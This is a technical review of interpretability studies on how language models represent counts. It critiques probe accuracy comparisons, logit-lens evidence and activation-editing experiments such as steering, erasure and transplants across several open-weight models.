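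In the letter-counting study, the probes and the models chose among different sets of counts. For each letter, Datta and colleagues collected 1,000 words without it, 1,000 with one occurrence, and so on until they ran short of words. The probe for a letter that rarely repeats therefore had fewer counts to choose from. Every probe could also get credit for words without the letter, which never appeared in the models' prompts. The probes' 80% and the models' 33% come from different tests, so the difference between them overstates the gap by an unknown amount.

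### Cues that the network may not treat as a count

A probe can also be more accurate than the network's own answers because it reads something that rises with the count. In the list study, each common word is a single token and the rest of the prompt is fixed, so the answer's position gives the exact number of items. A probe would score perfectly on a network that tracked only position, and the network's wrong answers wouldn't mean that it had formed a count and failed to report it.

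The probes in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* have the same problem. They use 13 prompts, each repeating one word between 3 and 15 times. The paper's probe on Llama-3.2-1B has an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onwards, but a probe that read only the token's position would also give this result.

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks because no word appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising whole words. However, the same word pieces recur in different words, so a probe could learn how many *i*'s each piece contributes and add them up. It could also estimate the count from word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

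A probe could estimate a count in a video partly from the clip's duration. Cosmos-Reason2 receives four frames per second, so a longer clip produces more input and moves the end of the prompt to a later position. A probe after the first of the model's 36 blocks already had an error of 2.91, compared with 3.91 for the model's answer. Duration doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage, because among clips whose lengths fell in the same two-second range, the final probe had an error of 2.87, compared with 4.59 for the answer.

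### The state behind the answer

A probe on an early layer shows what information is present there, but the output stage reads only the last layer. Garcia's probe reads layer 2, where it had an $R^2$ of 0.993 on test prompts. At the last layer, $R^2$ was 0.974. If the counts from 1 to 9 were equally common and the errors roughly normal, the last-layer figure would correspond to a typical error of about 0.42 counts, and rounding the estimate would give the exact count about 77% of the time. Some of the gap in accuracy between the probe and the network's answer may therefore arise before the output stage.

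Probe accuracy also depends on token position. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues' probes were over 90% accurate on individual tokens in early layers and over 80% accurate at the end of the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. They acknowledge this loss, which weakens their broader claim that the failure isn't one of representation.

Numbers above nine cause another difficulty. Many models write "11" as two tokens and predict the second digit from a new hidden state after writing the first. At the end of the prompt, these models only have to predict "1" for every count from 10 to 19. For these counts, only the first digit of the answer comes from the state that the probe reads, although *RepProbe* describes its probe and the model's answer as two readings of the same state.

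Ait Hou and colleagues saw the error occur at the second digit. When they supplied the first "1" for a list of 11 items, Qwen2.5-32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and the correct "1" only 0.111. To explain why the model answers 12, a researcher should therefore also probe the state after the first digit.

### Equal capacity

Suppose a study avoids all these problems, and the probe reads the final state from which the network produces a one-token answer. The language head, the output layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, is a linear map like the probe. According to *RepProbe*, any count the probe recovers from that state must therefore be available to the head too.

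This is correct about what the head could do with different weights. If a developer replaced the head's weights for twenty number tokens with the probe's, the head would rank those tokens almost as the probe does. But the actual head has fixed weights, which it learned while predicting all kinds of text. The digit 7 follows prices, dates and chapter headings far more often than a list of seven things. Garcia notes that training pushes a token's output weights towards the average state that precedes it, so states from counting tasks have little influence on the digits' weights.

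The probe's weights come from 1,000 clips labelled for this one question. The list study shows how much a probe depends on such labels. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a ridge probe to lists of up to ten items, and it predicted just under ten for every longer list. A probe fitted to the full range worked well, so part of what it appeared to find came from the labels.

Matching the probe's capacity to the output head's can't locate the fault either. Qwen3-8B's head maps 4,096 activations to about 152,000 logits. That many logits normally determine the rescaled final state completely, so another linear map could recover from the logits anything a linear probe finds in that state. By this standard, the count reaches the output whenever a probe can decode it from the final state, whatever the network answers.

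### The angle between the probe and the output weights

Garcia offers a geometric explanation of why the head doesn't read the count. The count probe is nearly at right angles to the output weights for number tokens. The cosine between them, which is 0 at a right angle, averaged 0.016 in absolute value and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. Random directions gave 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to produce reached 0.115, so higher values are possible.

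Two readouts can be at right angles and still read the same quantity. For example, if a state has two units that both hold the count, $h = (c, c)$, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, yet each returns the count exactly. Real states have thousands of correlated activations, so they can have many nearly perpendicular readouts of the same quantity.

The paper's other results are also evidence against the angle as an explanation. On passages written in more natural language, the average cosine was 0.015, about the same as before, but Qwen3-8B answered correctly 88.7% of the time. Fine-tuning only the output weights for the nine digits on counting examples raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, even though the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still within the range that supposedly marks the failure.

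In the most successful repair, Garcia applied LoRA to parts of the attention modules and left the output weights unchanged. LoRA trains small additional matrices while the original weights stay frozen. When the training used only this counting task, accuracy in ordinary text generation rose from 7.2% to between 94.5% and 97.0%. At layer 2, the angle between the probe and the digit weights hardly changed.

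With LoRA, the probe's $R^2$ at the last layer rose from 0.974 to 0.998, and the correct digit's median rank among all tokens improved from about 56,000th to first. LoRA made the final state carry the count more precisely and in a form the existing head could read. Garcia calls this a correction of routing, which fits the evidence better than the paper's main claim about misaligned output weights. That explanation also means the network's internal processing was part of the problem.

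### Preferred answers

The wrong answers suggest another cause. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right for every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. It was right for 75% of lists of 12, 25% of lists of 13 and none of the lists of 15. Gemma-2-27B also tends to replace odd counts with nearby even ones, but the smaller Gemma-2-9B doesn't. Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo-2-32B's clustered on 8, 9 and 11. Ait Hou and colleagues rightly conclude that these are separate failures. Probes recover the true count in all of the models, so their success doesn't explain why the errors differ.

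In letter counting, Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" regardless of the word, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the possible counts. A network can favor one answer even when its logits still contain the count. Suppose the logit for each digit $k$ is $-(k-c)^2/2$, which is highest at the true count $c$, but the digit 8 always gets an extra 20. The network then answers "8" for every count from 2 to 9. Subtracting 20 from the logit for 8 would correct every answer. If the digit logits didn't vary with the count at all, no such correction would help, even if a probe could read the count elsewhere in the network's state.

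Several papers describe this kind of preference as suppressing a correct answer. They use the logit lens, which applies the language head to states from earlier layers to see what the network would answer if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues applied it to about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. In the last layer, the probability of the model's habitual answer rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B.

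Selecting only wrong answers guarantees that the wrong answer is ahead by the end, so its lead can be expected to grow somewhat. In Qwen, the same push towards "1" would presumably help on words where 1 is correct. The researchers could test this by comparing the push across words with different true counts. If it stays the same, the last layers are adding a fixed preference rather than suppressing the correct count in particular.

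*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* claims that a late feed-forward block in Llama-3.2-1B overwrites the correct count with "8". But the logit lens gave "12" just before that block for every length tested from 8 to 15 items, so the block overwrote a correct answer only for lists of 12. For lists of 8 it wrote the correct answer, and for the other lengths it replaced one wrong answer with another. Removing the block's contribution sometimes changed the answer, from "8" to "16" for the longest lists, but the answer was never correct.

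### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts which change would close the gap, either by making the network's answer as accurate as the probe's or by making the probe less accurate. The researcher should fit every correction on the training seeds and score it on new ones, as with any probe.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network chooses among more answers than the probe | Compare only the logits for the probe's classes | The answer catches up |
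| The network prefers certain numbers | Fit one offset for each number's logit | The answer catches up |
| The network miscounts in a consistent way | Predict the true count from the answer alone | This prediction matches the probe |
| The probe reads a correlated cue | Test inputs on which the cue and the count disagree | The probe loses its lead |
| The output weights miss a count in the final state | Retrain only the weights for number tokens | The answer catches up |

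Garcia ran enough of these tests on Qwen3-8B to show how much each one recovers:

| Readout of the passage count | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most likely of all tokens | 0.0% |
| Most likely of the nine digits | 13.7% |
| Most likely of the nine digits, with retrained output weights | 60.7% |
| Rounded probe on an early layer | 98.7% |

Restricting the answer set explains very little of this gap, but retraining the digits' output weights closes more than half of it. Garcia attributes the rest to competition from other tokens, but no other token can compete when only nine digits are allowed. Either the final state holds the count less clearly than the early layer does, or the retraining was inadequate. In what appears to be a separate check, a logistic regression on final-layer states reached 100% accuracy. If the prompts were equally hard, this would suggest that the retraining was inadequate,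 because the nine retrained rows of output weights are also a linear classifier.

The same retrained weights scored 0% in ordinary generation because the model began with phrases like "Let's see" instead of a digit. When Garcia restricted its output to digits, it scored 59.2%. An answer marked wrong may therefore reflect the required format rather than a wrong count.

*RepProbe* restricts the answers by comparing the logits for the words "one" to "twenty", which are single tokens. Qwen3-VL then settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen" across the range of counts. Restricting the network to the probe's 20 classes didn't make it accurate, but fitted offsets could correct a strong bias toward one word. The word logits may also be poor evidence, since the prompt asked for an integer and the models normally answer in digits.

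A consistent miscount is easy to mistake for an output failure. If a network misses one item in five and outputs the smaller total, a probe fitted to the true counts learns to multiply the stored total by 1.25. The probe is then more accurate than the network's answer, even though the output stage works correctly. A consistent miscount can't fully explain Qwen2.5-32B's errors on lists, however. The model usually answers 12 for both 11 and 12 items, so no rule based on the answer alone could get both right. The probe was right for 85% of the lists of 11 and 75% of the lists of 12.

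Ait Hou and colleagues also probed for the models' own answers. On lists that the models got wrong, probes recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, but the models' wrong answer only 40% to 76% of the time. This looks like evidence that the final state encodes the true count more strongly than the wrong answer.

However, the language head always reads the answer's first token from that state, so a low score must partly reflect the probe's limits. A regression along one direction suits a count that rises evenly, but not answers that jump between even numbers. The model may also not have settled on the second digit yet at that position. A fairer test would fit a separate logistic regression for each digit, using the state from which the model produces that digit.

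The most useful figure here is the probe's accuracy on the lists the model answered wrongly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe was right on 85% of those lists and on 95% of the lists the model got right, so the count was somewhat harder to read when the answer was wrong. The share of all lists on which the probe was right and the model wrong adds little by itself. It was 25%, and unrelated errors would give about 27%, since the probe was right on 92% of all lists and the model wrong on 30%.

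Asking Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B to list the items before answering raised their accuracy to at least 98% on lists of 10 to 15 items. This shows that they can count such lists, but not that they had the total at the start, because writing the items out gives them another chance to count.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors inside the network by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block. This corrected about 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers overall but made 182 correct answers wrong.

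## Testing whether the network uses the count

A researcher can test whether a network uses its count by shifting a state along the probe's direction, erasing that direction, or transplanting states from a run with a different count.

### Three edits and their controls

To shift a state, she adds a vector that raises the probe's reading by a chosen amount $\delta$. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the smallest such change is

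$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} .$$

In a variant called clamping, the researcher chooses the shift $\delta$ separately for each state so that the probe's reading equals a fixed target, such as 12. If the network uses the count that the probe reads, its answer should change by $\delta$, so a plot of the change in the answer against $\delta$ should have a slope of one.

The smallest change to the activations that shifts a probe's reading can differ from the change that a different count would cause. Suppose one unit holds the count plus some noise, $c + n$, and a second unit holds only $n$. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ reads the count exactly. The smallest change that raises its reading by 2 adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second. If the network's output depends only on the first unit, its answer rises by 1 instead of 2. Adding the difference between the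 average activations for two counts that are 2 apart avoids this problem, because it raises the first unit by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

Erasing the direction gives every state the same reading:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar{h})}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w ,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. If the network uses the count, its answer should stop depending on the targets before the edit. In the imagined tally network, erasing the count at step 30 sets the unit to 3, the average at that step, and the network prints 3 plus the number of later targets. The recording network, which stores each symbol in its own unit, behaves differently. If a sequence has ten targets instead of the average six, erasing the total subtracts only $4/60 \approx 0.07$ from each unit, and the network can still repeat the sequence correctly.

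Removing one direction may not be enough, since a new probe can often read the same property from the directions that remain. The researcher can keep fitting probes and removing their directions until a new linear probe does no better than its baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied erasure to the language model BERT. They removed properties such as part of speech from its representations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. The model did not necessarily use the properties that a probe could read well to predict words. Erasure is harder to interpret for a count, because the directions that predict it often predict position too. If the answers get worse, the network may have needed the position rather than the count.

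A transplant replaces states in one run, the recipient, with states from another, the donor. Suppose the transplant happens at step 30, when four targets have appeared in the recipient's sequence and six in the donor's, and three more targets follow in the recipient's sequence. The network should answer 9 if it continues from the transplanted state and 7 if the transplant has no effect.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a changed answer would mean |
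|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Adds a random vector as long as the shift | Any disturbance of that size can change the answer |
| Sham edit | Writes the recipient's own states back | The editing procedure itself changes the answer |
| Same-count donor | Transplants states from another run with the same count | The states carry something else that affects the answer |

Random vectors are a fairly weak control in a large network. With 4,096 activations, only about 0.02% of a random vector's squared length falls along any given direction, so the vector may barely overlap with the directions that affect later layers. A stricter control is a random direction chosen from those along which the network's actual activations vary.

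### Editing the final token

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (first version, May 2026), Dai and Fan looked for the count inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The model counted identical items correctly until its first error at 27 items, after which it often gave certain answers, such as 60. Using only strings that the model had counted correctly, they fitted a line to the states at the final token, where the model produces its answer. At four layers, the projection onto this line followed the count closely until the model failed, and then stopped following it.

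They then tried to restore the count. In 40 trials on strings that were too long for the model, they clamped the final-token state to the value the line predicted for the true count, but this did not reliably correct the answers. They also transplanted states from strings of 1 to 26 items into a string of ten items. Replacing the final token's state changed the answer only in late layers, at about layer 51 or 53 of 62 (the paper gives both numbers). Replacing the states at all the item positions had a stronger effect and worked best around layer 31. They concluded that the model first builds the count across the items and later moves it to the final token.

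The later version, by Dai and Fan, tests this account on six other open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. On held-out counts within the range each model could handle, their ridge regressions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.999 at every layer they probed. Exact match was highest in early layers, at 69% to 96%, and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

Past the point of failure, the early-layer reading kept rising with the true count. It rose by 0.32 to 0.51 for each extra item in five models, and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. In all six models, the last-layer reading fell as the count rose. No layer gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. The later version thus reported a weak signal of magnitude, whereas the first reported that the linear pattern had vanished. Gemma 3 27B is not among the six models, so the results may differ because the models differ.

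Both versions apply a line fitted on short strings to longer ones. A flatter slope shows that the states no longer follow that line, but a probe fitted to the longer strings might still distinguish their counts.

Editing the readable count at the final token had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers generated about 1,500 answers after clamping the state to different counts or moving it by multiples of the average step between counts. Some edits were large, and in one model a clamp of 20 counts moved the last-layer state by 57% of the distance between real states for different counts. The answer changed only when extreme targets were used in the last two layers of gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes pushed it to one fixed wrong value.

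This null result is more informative because a different edit at the same position succeeded. When the researchers replaced the whole last-layer state with a donor's, each model produced the first token of the donor's answer in all 20 of its trials. The transplant still worked when they reset the probe's coordinate to the recipient's value, while transferring that coordinate alone never worked. So the last layer holds an answer that an edit can change, but the models do not take it from the direction the probe found. The coordinate accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two count states, so a transplant without it still transfers nearly the whole state.

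Erasure gave the same result. Removing the probe's direction from the last layer changed none of the 20 test answers in any model, while removing the directions of the output weights for the answer tokens changed at least 14. This agrees with Garcia's finding that count probes are nearly perpendicular to the output weights. However, edits along the output weights change the answer's scores by construction, and they had the same effect when the models copied or looked up a number. The models use these directions to output numbers in general, so the edits don't show how the models count.

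### What a failed edit leaves open

The researcher may have edited the wrong layer. In the early layers of Dai and Fan's models, even replacing the entire activation at the final token with one from another run had no effect on the answer. The first layer where this replacement produced the other run's answer at least 80% of the time ranged from layer 20 of 36 in gpt-oss-120b to layer 49 of 52 in Muse Glimmer 30B. After an edit in the early layers, later layers recompute the answer from other token positions, so no edit at the final token could have worked there. Dai and Fan's probes were most accurate in these early layers, so failed attempts to change the answer there by shifting activations along a probe's direction don't show whether the model uses that direction.

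The position can be wrong too. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow the order of three or five objects through sequences of up to 100 rearrangements. They worked out in advance what probes and transplants should find if a model used each of four algorithms. Their transplants compared two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on the altered sequence, restored the original states at every position up to some point in one layer, and measured the recovery as

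$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}} ,$$

where $D$ is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A value near 1 means that the restored states include something the answer depends on.

Each layer appeared to combine neighbouring blocks of rearrangements into blocks twice as long, and the models did not update the order one step at a time. Some models first computed whether the final order required an odd or even number of swaps and used this to narrow the possibilities. For every model, the probes and transplants indicated the same one of these two patterns. Li and colleagues caution that matching an algorithm's predicted pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

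A network can also add in blocks. Suppose a transformer's state at layer $\ell$ holds the number of targets among the last $2^\ell$ symbols. By layer 5 this covers 32 symbols, so the state at step 20 holds the exact running count and a probe can read it. But the total at step 30 is the sum of the layer 4 states at steps 14 and 30. Editing the state at step 20 in layer 4 or 5 would not change that total, even though the network counts correctly and a count is present at every step.

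The network may also hold several copies of the count. If it averages two copies, changing one by 2 moves the answer by 1. If it takes the larger, lowering one copy has no effect. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found something close to the second case. They studied lists of one to nine items, mainly in Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, and swapped the last item's states between lists of different lengths. When the donor list was longer, the answer tended to follow the donor's count. When the donor list was shorter, the answer tended to be the recipient's count minus one, which is the count at the item before the edited one. The models therefore seemed to output the largest count still present in the list.

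Separators also hold copies of the count. In some lists, Hasani and colleagues could read the count more clearly from the commas than from the items. The third comma gave 4, the position of the next item. When they replaced the state of every comma with that of the first, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.75 in lists of one repeated item and by 0.97 in lists of different items. They conclude that the models rely on separators as a shortcut. Editing only the items could therefore fail to change the answer, because the commas preserve the original count. Giving every comma the same state is a severe disruption, so a control that replaces the commas' states with those from another list of the same length would strengthen the conclusion.

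The code may also be nonlinear. If counts lie on a circle, a straight shift moves the state off the circle, to a point the network may never have encountered. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem in the line-break study by moving states to the averages for real counts. Dai and Fan tested one circular code, which repeats every ten counts, by rotating its pair of directions. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never by the predicted amount. This is evidence against that code at the last layer, but there could be others.

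### Shifting the count across the items

Since final-token edits failed, Dai and Fan shifted the count at the item positions. They collected the state at every item of a long string to get a typical state for each running count, then found the few directions that best described how these states change as the count rises. In a shorter string, they replaced the part of each item's state along these directions with the part for a count shifted by $\delta$, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They varied $\delta$ from −8 to 8 and measured the slope of the answer against $\delta$.

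The table gives the slope at each model's most responsive layer, and at both responsive layers of gpt-oss-20b. A full response would be 1.

| Model and layer | Count shift | Random shift | Final token only | Count shift, past the point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
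| Gemma 4 26B, 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the six models responded, and only in their middle layers. At the first layer the researchers edited, about a quarter of the way through each network, the slope was zero in every model. This suggests that later layers recomputed the count from the items. In the three models that did not respond, the sensitive layers may lie between the ones tested, since the researchers edited each model at no more than four depths. Or those models may read the count by a route that the edit misses.

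The result is clearest at layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, where the count shift had a slope of 0.43 and both controls were close to zero. It is less clear at layer 17, where the random shift had more than half the effect of the count shift. Gemma's result is also less clear, because the random shift had a slope of −0.24. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and reversing it would give a slope of roughly +0.24, nearly half of Gemma's response to the count shift.

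The directions that the researchers edited held between 64% and 99.9% of the variance in the item states. At the upper end, the edit replaces almost everything that differs between one item and the next, so it is much closer to swapping in another item's whole state than to shifting the state along a single probe direction. Using random vectors as a control doesn't account for how much of the state the edit replaces.

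Hasani and colleagues made a similar edit in shorter lists. They averaged the states at each list position over many types of item. To make the third item look like the sixth, for example, they subtracted the average for position 3 from the average for position 6 and added the difference to the third item's state in layers 21 to 26.

The score was the average of the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's probability, so a complete switch would score 1. The language model scored 0.60 to 0.85, and the vision-language model scored 0.25 to 0.62. Vectors from one counting task also worked in another, such as counting animals, so they were not specific to one kind of item. But position in the list and the running count were the same number, so the vectors would have changed both.

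### Transplanting a count into another run

Dai and Fan used transplants to test whether a model would continue counting from a donor's total. They ran this test on only the three models that had responded to the shifts. Each time, they ran a donor string and a recipient string separately, then wrote the states of the donor's last few items over those of the recipient's last few. They did this at every layer from a chosen starting layer upwards and restored the recipient's states at all earlier positions. Then they added more items, which neither run had processed, and asked for the total.

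If the donor has 26 items, the recipient 20, and five more follow, the model should answer 31 if it continues from the transplanted states and 25 if it counts the items in the text. The researchers chose the number of items and the starting layer on one set of pairs, then kept them fixed for tests on new pairs. The answer exactly matched the prediction in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

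The controls for gpt-oss-20b are convincing. Sham edits changed none of 13 answers, and donors with the same count changed none of eight, even though different padding put those donors at different positions in the prompt. When the transplanted states came from an earlier part of the donor string, the model continued from the count at that earlier point. Disruption alone would not produce such specific totals. However, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 50% to 100%.

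In Gemma, all nine exact answers came from transplants with a count no higher than the recipient's own, so the edit could precisely lower Gemma's count but not precisely raise it.

In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting the states of one, two or four items had no effect, but transplanting eight worked. Gemma needed twelve. The edit also had to start by about layer 8. These models therefore seem to recompute the total from the states of several recent items, rather than pass it along in one state as a recurrent network would.

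Hasani and colleagues drew a different conclusion from a related experiment. They replaced the first $k$ items of one list with the last $k$ items of another. If a six-item list supplies two items to a four-item list, a counter that continues from the donor list's count should end at $6 + 4 - 2 = 8$. With the question before the list, the language model scored 0.23 for one transplanted item, 0.90 for two and 0.71 for three, on the same scale as before. With the question after the list, no score exceeded 0.16.

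The researchers describe the counter as memoryless, meaning each update depends only on the latest count. The weak result for a single item does not fit that description well. Their other experiments also suggest that the counter does not always count everything so far. When a list contained two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple held a count of 4 instead of 6.

### What comes along with the count

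A successful transplant shows that the network uses some information in the copied states, which may include more than the count. In Shan and colleagues' chain-of-thought study, for example, the copied states held both the listed record and its place in the list.

Dai and Fan ran into this problem when they applied their transplant to a task without counting. They gave Gemma 4 26B a short history in which named objects swap places, then asked where each object was. In their first design, the donor history had a different last swap, and they transplanted the states from that swap's line. The model then placed all 144 affected objects in the donor's locations. But when asked what the last swap had been, it described the donor's swap in all 48 cases. The edit had changed the model's reading of the text, so they discarded the design.

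In the second design, the donor differed only in the first of two swaps, and the researchers transplanted the line for the second swap, whose text was the same in both runs. The model then gave the donor's locations in 28% to 59% of answers, depending on the number of objects and how the donor differed, compared with 13% to 39% after sham edits. It also described the first swap correctly in every history, so the edit had changed the tracked locations without changing that part of the record. The effect was weaker than in the first design, but it is much better evidence about tracking. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it reread the history and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases despite the transplant.

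The counting transplants have a related weakness, since the count and the length of the string coincide when every item is identical. Donors with the same count as the recipient but different padding rule out position in the whole prompt as the explanation, but string length could still explain the result because it also matches.

On Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, where count and length vary independently, the readouts had an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.99 for the count and 0.37 to 1.00 for the length. The count readout was within one of the true count 43% to 86% of the time, which was better than the models' own answers for four of the six models. It was exact only 19% to 29% of the time, while the models' answers were exact 10% to 48% of the time.

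The readout fitted on identical items did not work on the mixed sequences, so the direction it used was probably not specific to the count and may have partly tracked length. Dai and Fan report readouts but no edits for the mixed sequences. Transplanting states between two mixed sequences of equal length but different counts would show whether the models continue from the count itself.

### Fixed shifts and learned transformations

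In small recurrent networks, researchers can compare a fixed shift with more flexible edits. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained networks to repeat an eight-symbol sequence two, three or four times and then emit a stop symbol. The networks receive no further input once they start copying, so their state alone must determine when they stop, which requires a countdown instead of a running count.

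Dräger edited the state at the boundary between copies to make the network stop one copy early. The simplest edit added the average difference between states with one more and one fewer copy remaining. The more flexible one also let the change depend on the state:

$$T(h) = h + \bar{\delta} + M(h - \bar{h}) ,$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average difference, $\bar{h}$ is the average starting state, and $M$ is a matrix fitted on separate sequences. These are the average results for five networks with 128 units on new sequences:

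| Edit | Stops at the right step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Learned transformation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Transformation learned from shuffled target states | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |

Applying the average difference produces most of the effect, so much of the change that removes a copy is the same for every sequence. The rest depends on which symbols the network is storing. Testing only this same shift for every sequence would therefore have underestimated how reliably the state controls stopping.

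However, the flexible edit acts on the whole state, and its large fitted matrix raises the same concern as a flexible probe. Dräger acknowledges that the transformation does not isolate the number of copies remaining. The experiment also can't distinguish a count of copies from a count of steps, because every sequence has eight symbols. Varying the sequence length would separate the two.

Dräger also trained linear networks whose memory consists of 64 rotating pairs of units. In these networks, a single fixed vector, scaled to the desired number of copies, produced a completely correct output 91% to 97% of the time. It worked for five copies, one more than in training, but failed for six. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

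The fitting procedure chose this vector to produce the right output. Its success shows that some direction can control when the network stops, but the network's own states may not vary along it. The average difference caused by the networks' own count instructions is a fairer test of whether their states vary along a direction that controls stopping, and it worked 55% to 72% of the time.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, searched for the right directions with a more general method. It extends distributed alignment search, which learns a change of coordinates so that swapping a few coordinates between runs changes the output as swapping a variable would in a simple program. For a counting program, swapping the number variable should give the recipient run the donor run's count and leave everything else unchanged.

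They found number variables of this kind in two types of recurrent network, although these were graded and not exact symbols. They also showed that transformers with too few layers can't solve their tasks by updating a stored state at each step and must go back to the earlier inputs. In such a transformer, transplanting the state from one step could fail even when the network counts correctly.
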